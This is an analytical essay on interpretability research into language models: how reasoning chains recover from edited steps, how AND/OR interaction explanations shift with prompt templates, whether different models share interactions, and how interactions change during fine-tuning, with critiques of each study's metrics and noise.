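An argument close to the one Chen and colleagues make is sound. If a conclusion follows only from six facts together, a model that uses them properly should favour it much more strongly when all six are visible than when any one is missing. This would appear as a strong sixth-order AND interaction. Finding only low-order interactions would then suggest that the model had used a shortcut or already knew the answer. But this test requires problems that depend on many facts, and the legal study deliberately used simple cases.

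Reasoning models provide evidence against the broader claim. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) collected 600 competition mathematics problems that nine open models had all solved after writing out their reasoning. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, and all nine are modest compared with the strongest systems of late 2026. Correct answers alone don't prove that the written steps produced them, but a finding about immediate verdicts in simple criminal cases is no reason to doubt that models can solve problems in many steps.

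### Changing the steps of a written chain

To find out whether the written steps matter, one can change them. von Recum and colleagues started with chains that had led to correct answers and divided them into steps at blank lines. They cut each chain at a point about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, changed the text before the cut, and let the same model continue from there. They made seven kinds of change:

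| Purpose | Changes |
|---|---|
| Harmless | A step written by another model; a paraphrase of the whole chain so far |
| Noise | Random characters; an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph |
| Misleading | A wrong reasoning step; an invented mathematical fact; the start of reasoning on another topic |

Besides the mathematics problems, they used 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They generated eight continuations of each altered chain, about 2.9 million in all. They called a model robust on a problem if at least five of the eight reached the correct answer.

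The models were robust in most cases, often almost perfectly so. Larger models recovered more reliably than smaller ones, and early changes did more damage than late ones. Recovery often took a lot of extra text. Some chains became more than three times as long after noise or misleading changes. The models often recovered through short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check".

Paraphrasing unexpectedly lowered accuracy and shortened the chains, even though it kept the content of the reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues connect this with the loss of expressions of doubt, since the paraphrases were more confident in style. This may be right, but the paraphrase also rewrote the entire chain up to the cut, while the other changes affected only the latest step, so part of the difference could come from the larger amount of altered text.

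The models may have been robust because they noticed the damage and repaired it, or because the damaged step never mattered. The extra length and the expressions of doubt favour repair, at least for the noisy and misleading changes. The experiment used only problems that all the models could already solve, and recovery may be harder on problems at the limit of their abilities.

Most of these changes affect a single step, so measuring interactions could in principle add information. If two steps state the same intermediate result, changing either one alone may have no effect, while changing both ruins the answer. A test that changes one step at a time would miss this OR interaction. An analyst could look for such cases by treating ten steps as input phrases and scoring the final answer on all 1,024 masked versions of the chain.

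But masking a finished chain can be misleading in a different way. Suppose a model has to calculate 12 × 15 + 20 and writes "12 × 15 = 180" followed by "180 + 20 = 200". These are invented scores for the answer "200", measured from the version with both steps masked:

| Steps left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "12 × 15 = 180" | 3 |
| "180 + 20 = 200" | 7 |
| both | 7 |

The sparsest explanation has an effect of 4 for the second step and an OR effect of 3 for the two steps together. It contains no AND interaction, although the model needed the first step to write the second. The second step already contains the answer, so the first adds nothing when both are visible. A chain of fifty steps could have an equally simple explanation. Low-order interactions would therefore be compatible with long reasoning even if the input phrases were the reasoning steps themselves.

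One solution is to score each step given the earlier ones. Masking "12 × 15 = 180" should then lower the score for "180 + 20 = 200", which would reveal the dependence. However, this shows only what supports the sentence the model wrote. Without the first step, the model might find 180 another way, but it can't do so when the text is fixed.

The alternative is to mask combinations of steps and let the model continue freely, as von Recum and colleagues do after their changes. The score would then be the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. This takes many more runs, because the interaction between two steps combines four such shares. With eight continuations per share, the interaction's standard error could be as high as 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 400 continuations per share, or 1,600 for a single pair of steps.

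## Do the interactions stay the same when the prompt or the model changes?

If an interaction describes how a model arrives at an answer, it should stay the same after changes that have nothing to do with the question, such as replacing "Answer" with "ANSWER". Qin and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested this on 50 open models and found that most salient interactions change. Two other 2026 studies compare interactions between models and during fine-tuning, and their results seem more encouraging. The extent to which the three studies disagree depends on what each one measures and how much of the change comes from the extraction procedure rather than the model.

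### A change of capital letters

The 50 models have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and half of them belong to the Qwen family. The questions come from ARC, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers exams in many subjects. Qin and colleagues put each question into five templates. The first has the question, the line "Answers:", four options marked "A." to "D.", and "Answer:" at the end. The others use capitals, double the colons, do both, or write "A)" instead of "A.". Unlike the substitution tests on legal cases, these edits don't change the facts.

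The words of the question and its options are the input phrases, and the template stays visible as background. For each pair of templates, the researchers compared the effects on the score of the correct option. These are the shares of salient interactions when the model's output differed between the two templates:

| What happened to the effect | Share |
|---|---|
| It reversed sign | about 50% |
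| It kept its sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half | 42.6–47.4% |
| It kept its sign and a similar size | 2.7–6.8% |

When the output stayed the same, the interactions were more stable, but most still fell into the first two groups. In the individual cases Qin and colleagues show, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were unstable even though the output did not change.

In one example, a model was asked which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt changed its answer from the correct "dogs" to "chickens". The effect of {lay, eggs} hardly changed, but the effect of {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} fell from 0.5175 to −0.0594. This plausibly explains the mistake, since a correct answer needs the second combination.

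The averages are harder to interpret. If two lists of effects were unrelated, and each contained as many positive as negative effects, about half of the signs would differ, which matches the 50% in the table. Either capitalizing a few letters changes nearly everything the model does with the question, or many of the interactions being compared are noise.

Qin and colleagues prefer the first reading and describe the changes behind an unchanged answer as hidden instability. Their five templates could be used to test this. If the instability is real, questions whose interactions change between two templates should be more likely to get a different answer under a third. Changes in interactions should also predict a different answer better than the margin by which the model preferred its first choice, which can be measured without interaction analysis.

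### How the sensitivity metric works

To rank the models, Qin and colleagues divide the change in each effect by the average of its two strengths:

change(S) = |I(S) − I′(S)| / ( ( |I(S)| + |I′(S)| ) / 2 )

I(S) and I′(S) are the rescaled effects of the same set S under two templates. The metric averages this quantity over every interaction that is salient under at least one of the two templates, then over all pairs of templates and all questions. Its value is 0 if nothing changed and at most 2.

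The first two rows below are the published pairs from the egg question. The others are invented.

| Effect with the first template | Effect with the second | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6242, {lay, eggs} | 0.6076 | 0.03 |
| 0.5175, {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} | −0.0594 | 2 |
| 0.5175 | 0.0594 | 1.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | −0.90 | 2 |
| 0.11 | −0.01 | 2 |

When an interaction's sign reverses, the distance between its two effects equals the sum of their strengths, so the score is always exactly 2. An interaction that goes from strong support to strong opposition therefore scores the same as one that moves from just above the threshold to just below zero. The published {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} is closer to the second case. Its effect of −0.0594 is weaker than the threshold of 0.1, so "disappeared" describes the change better than "reversed".

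The metric also gives every interaction the same weight. The two published pairs average about 1.01. Dividing the total change by the total average strength would instead give 0.66, because the stable interaction is stronger. Weak interactions are more numerous and more easily disturbed, so a weighted metric would probably make most models look steadier.

The effects under each template are also rescaled so that the strongest equals 1, which means a change in the strongest effect changes the rescaled values of all the others. Suppose the strongest effect rises from 5 to 10 while another stays at 2. The second effect's rescaled value falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which counts as a change of 0.67 even though the effect itself is the same. If a template doubled every effect, the measured change would be 0.

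On ARC, the models' scores range from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These are high. If every effect kept its sign and only shrank, even the lowest score would mean that each had lost more than three quarters of its strength.

For comparison, suppose each salient interaction under one template were paired with an unrelated effect a tenth as strong under the other. The change would be 2 when the signs differed and about 1.64 when they agreed, or 1.82 on average. The most sensitive models are not far below that average.

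Qin and colleagues support the metric with two checks. First, models with lower scores also tend to give the same answer across templates. Second, the ranking of models barely depends on the arbitrary choice of salience threshold, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 across 16 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20. However, all 16 rankings use the same extracted effects, so the second check can't detect errors in the extraction.

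### Which models are less sensitive

Four factors were associated with lower sensitivity: fine-tuning on instructions or dialogue, larger size, a dense architecture, and worked examples in the prompt. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The table gives one comparison for each of the first three factors, with scores on ARC.

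| Factor | More sensitive | Less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B, base: 1.655 | Llama-3-8B, instruct: 1.473 |
| Size | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5 billion parameters: 1.684 | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72 billion: 1.268 |
| Architecture | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, mixture of experts, 3 billion active: 1.580 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, dense: 1.483 |

The evidence on fine-tuning is the most consistent. The fine-tuned version scored lower in 14 of 15 pairs and slightly higher in the other, OLMoE. The average drop across all 15 was about 0.09. Qin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models have learned the purpose of a template and so attend to the question.

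Size has a clear effect in the Qwen and Llama-2 series, but a weaker one in the OLMo models. The OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters have nearly the same scores, at 1.629, 1.631 and 1.623. In the first OLMo generation, which the size comparison leaves out, the effect is reversed, and the score rises from 1.632 for the base model with 1 billion parameters to 1.699 for the one with 7 billion.

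The effect of architecture is the least certain of the four. Mixture-of-experts models use few of their parameters at a time, so Qin and colleagues matched four of them with dense models that use a similar number. The dense model was less sensitive in all four pairs. But one of those dense models is the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, which is unusually stable. OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a dense model of the same size, had a sensitivity score of 1.739, higher than the 1.723 of OLMoE's instruct version.

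In the Mistral family, the base mixture-of-experts model is the less sensitive one, and the researchers attribute this to its larger number of active parameters. They suspect that changing the template sends words to different experts. They could check this by recording which experts process the same words under each template.

The tests with worked examples used the two templates that differed most in the zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no examples. Sensitivity fell in every model tested, and for most of them the first example made the largest difference. The drop is more impressive because the examples repeat the odd formatting, which adds to the differences between the two prompts. However, the published prompts with examples also begin with an instruction to choose the single best answer, which the published zero-shot templates lack, so some of the improvement may come from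 that instruction.

Qin and colleagues divided the interactions into low, middle and high orders, which for a 13-word question means up to 4 words, 5 to 8, and 9 or more. All four factors reduced sensitivity most in low-order interactions. The researchers call this unexpected, because those interactions were already the least sensitive. High-order interactions stayed highly sensitive whatever the model. The researchers conclude that models learn stable simple patterns more easily than stable complex ones.

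Noise could also produce this pattern, because small errors in the scores build up as the order rises. If high-order effects are mostly accumulated error, their sensitivity will be near its maximum in every model, and fine-tuning will not lower it.

Qin and colleagues found that the same conclusions held on open-ended tasks from the Dolly-15k dataset, where they mainly tested the Llama-2 family and also tried paraphrases and reordered instructions. Paraphrasing is a harder test because it can replace the input phrases. In one example, "bald or balding" became "losing their hair or bald", so part of any difference in the interactions comes from the new words.

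### The same prompt in different models

Comparing models is a second way to test whether interactions reflect something general. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 open models, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi-4 and the much older BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers took 20 sentence openings from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and selected ten meaningful words from each opening. To explain the same next word for both models in a pair, they chose the word with the best combined rank in the two models' predictions.

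An interaction counts as shared if it is salient in both models and has the same sign. Most interactions were not shared. The number shared ranged from 2 to 22, and the number not shared from 58 to 78. Both 2 + 78 and 22 + 58 equal 80, which suggests that each model contributed about 80 interactions per prompt. If so, the models shared between 2.5% and 27.5% of them.

The shared interactions had lower orders, were stronger on average, and cancelled each other less. For this reason, they account for much more of the score than their number suggests. Lou and colleagues measure their contribution like this:

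shared contribution = |sum of shared effects| / ( |sum of shared effects| + |sum of other effects| )

This contribution was 61% to 77% for the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and LLaMA3-8B, and lower for weaker or older models such as BERT and Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models are converging on a common set of patterns, while their remaining interactions behave like noise specific to each model.

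The 61% to 77% range describes net effects, not the share of interactions in common. Suppose the shared effects are all positive and add up to +4, and the other effects are +10 and −9. The shared contribution is 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%, but the shared interactions have only 4 / (4 + 10 + 9) ≈ 17% of the total strength.

The choice of next word also favours agreement between advanced models. Two advanced models are likely to assign a high probability to the same word, whereas a pair that includes a weak model may have to be compared on a word that one of them finds improbable. BERT and RoBERTa also differ from the other models because they were trained to fill gaps in a text rather than continue it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, one of the advanced models, is a further-trained Llama model, so its similarity to LLaMA3-8B is not evidence that the two converged independently. Comparing only pairs in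 which both models give the chosen word similar probabilities would show whether advanced models still agree more.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Lou and colleagues don't give a chance level, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Ten words allow 2,046 AND and OR interactions. The table assumes that each model has a random 80 of these, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The second and third rows assume that both models' interactions are more likely to involve single words or pairs. There are 110 such interactions, counting AND and OR separately.

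| How each model's 80 interactions are drawn | Expected number in common | With the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from all 2,046 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 40 from single words and pairs, 40 from the rest | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 60 from single words and pairs, 20 from the rest | 32.9 | 16.5 |

The lowest reported overlap, 2, is about what random selection would give. The highest, 22, is far above the first row but not far above the third. Two models can therefore share many interactions just because both mostly use small sets of words, without any further similarity in which words they combine.

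Chance also explains why shared interactions have lower orders. In the second row, single words and pairs make up only half of each model's interactions but about 95% of the overlap. There are few possible single words and pairs, so two models often share them by chance, but they rarely share a set of five words this way.

The shared interactions also cancel less partly because there are fewer of them. Ten equally strong effects with random signs leave about 25% of their total strength uncancelled on average, while seventy leave about 10%. A small group of shared interactions would therefore look more consistent than a large group of other interactions even if the signs in both groups were random.

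The contribution to the score is more convincing. If ten shared and seventy other effects were all equally strong and had random signs, the average shared contribution would be about a third, well below the 61% to 77% for advanced models. Strong effects that act in the same direction in both models are probably more than coincidence, though how the researchers chose the next word may explain some of the excess.

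A better baseline would keep each model's actual effects. For a given prompt, a researcher could shuffle the ten words in one model's list, so that the effect of one pair of words is assigned to a different pair, then count the overlap again and repeat this a few thousand times. Shuffling would preserve the orders, strengths and signs of the effects and remove only the match between the models on which words have which effects. This would require no further runs of the language models.

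### Why interactions can be shared and unstable

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their different measures. One reports that a model's interactions change with the capitalization of the prompt, and the other that different models have the same interactions. An interaction counts as shared if it is salient in both models with the same sign, while the sensitivity metric also takes the size of its effect into account. An interaction with an effect of 0.9 in one case and 0.2 in the other counts as shared, but its change under the sensitivity metric is 1.27, which Qin and colleagues would class as unstable.

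The headline figures also depend on different interactions. The shared contribution comes mostly from a few strong ones, while the sensitivity score depends mostly on the many weak ones. Suppose two lists of 80 interactions share 20, close to the best overlap that Lou and colleagues found. Together the lists contain 140 different interactions. If the 20 shared ones change by 0.5 on average and the other 120 by 1.8, the sensitivity score is about 1.61, well within the range that Qin and colleagues report for a single model.

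Both sets of results are compatible with a small, fairly stable set of strong interactions among few words and a larger set that varies from one extraction to the next. Qin and colleagues treat the larger set as real instability in the model's reasoning, whereas Lou and colleagues treat it as noise that the model has learned.

### What changes during fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They fine-tuned small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on data for emotion recognition, legal reasoning or general instruction following. At each point in training, they compared the model's interactions with those it had before fine-tuning.

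Zhang and colleagues report two stages of fine-tuning. In the first, which can end within about 1,000 training steps, the model loses many interactions and gains few. The lost interactions are mostly high-order, cancel each other almost completely, and are almost never shared with a second model. In the longer second stage, many new interactions of the same kind appear, while the gap between the model's errors on training and test data widens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, then starts to overfit, and that developers could use interactions to decide when to stop. The interactions that survive throughout are mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their strength is in interactions shared with the second model.

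This could help explain why fine-tuned models are less sensitive to templates. If fine-tuning removes unstable high-order interactions, the average over the remaining interactions will fall. But the two studies examine different kinds of fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues compare base models with the developers' general-purpose versions, whereas Zhang and colleagues start from models that had already been fine-tuned for general use.

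Their counting rules can also make noise look like learning. To count as preserved, an interaction must be salient at every checkpoint, and one that drops out and returns counts as newly emerged. Suppose the model doesn't change, but each weak interaction has a 90% chance of appearing in any one extraction. After ten checkpoints, only 35% would count as preserved.

Extraction noise can't be the only cause, because new interactions would then replace the lost ones from the start, but few appear in the first stage. The extraction procedure also stays the same throughout, so it is hard to explain by noise why the later growth accompanies a widening gap between training and test errors. Still, the link to overfitting is a correlation. Developers can already measure the gap in errors, so interactions would help them decide when to stop training only if they gave an earlier or more reliable warning.

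### How much of the instability comes from the extraction?

All three studies compare interactions from separate extractions, so a difference between two lists can come from the procedure as well as from the model. The two-phrase example from the discussion of longer answers shows how large this contribution can be. Each visible phrase, A or B, added 1 to the score, and two explanations with the same total strength fitted equally well:

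| Interaction | First explanation | Second explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| OR, A and B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AND, A and B | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the optimisation produced the first explanation for one template and the second for another, the sensitivity score would be 2, the maximum, even though the model behaved identically.

The best available evidence on real models comes from Chen and colleagues (2024), who extracted interactions twice from the same BERT model and found that the two runs shared only 11% to 21% of their strongest interactions. Lou and colleagues found an overlap of up to 27.5% between different models. The overlap between two models can therefore be about as large as the overlap between two runs on one model. This comparison is loose, because the models, prompts and cut-offs differ and the 2024 test ignored the interactions' signs, but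 it shows that we can learn little about two models from a low overlap between their interactions.

Neither Qin and colleagues nor Lou and colleagues report extracting interactions twice from the same model and prompt. Qin and colleagues make the models always choose the most probable next token, which removes randomness from the answers but does not affect how the optimisation splits the scores.

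Rounding may add to the problem. Their models ran in half precision, a number format that saves memory but keeps only about three significant digits. A model computes probabilities from raw scores called logits, and in this format a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of about 0.016. An effect among all 13 words of the egg question combines 8,192 scores, so rounding errors of that size would typically build up to about 0.4, enough to decide the sign of a weak effect. Lou and colleagues allow for small errors of this kind in their extraction, but the procedure that Qin and colleagues describe has no such correction.

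Extraction noise is unlikely to explain all of the differences between models, because the sensitivity scores follow the consistency of the models' answers and, in some families, fall steadily as the models get larger. The ranking of the models is therefore more believable than the scores themselves. Until someone measures how two extractions from an unchanged prompt would score, we can't conclude from a score of 1.5 that a template changed most of a model's reasoning.

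That measurement would need no new runs of the language model, because the masked scores already exist. A researcher could repeat the optimisation from several random starting points under one template, calculate the sensitivity between the resulting lists, and compare it with the sensitivity between templates. Using only AND effects would be even simpler, because the scores determine those effects uniquely.

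A stricter test would apply the joint extraction method from 2024 to two templates instead of two models. Any remaining difference would be needed to account for the model's scores, apart from small errors in those scores.
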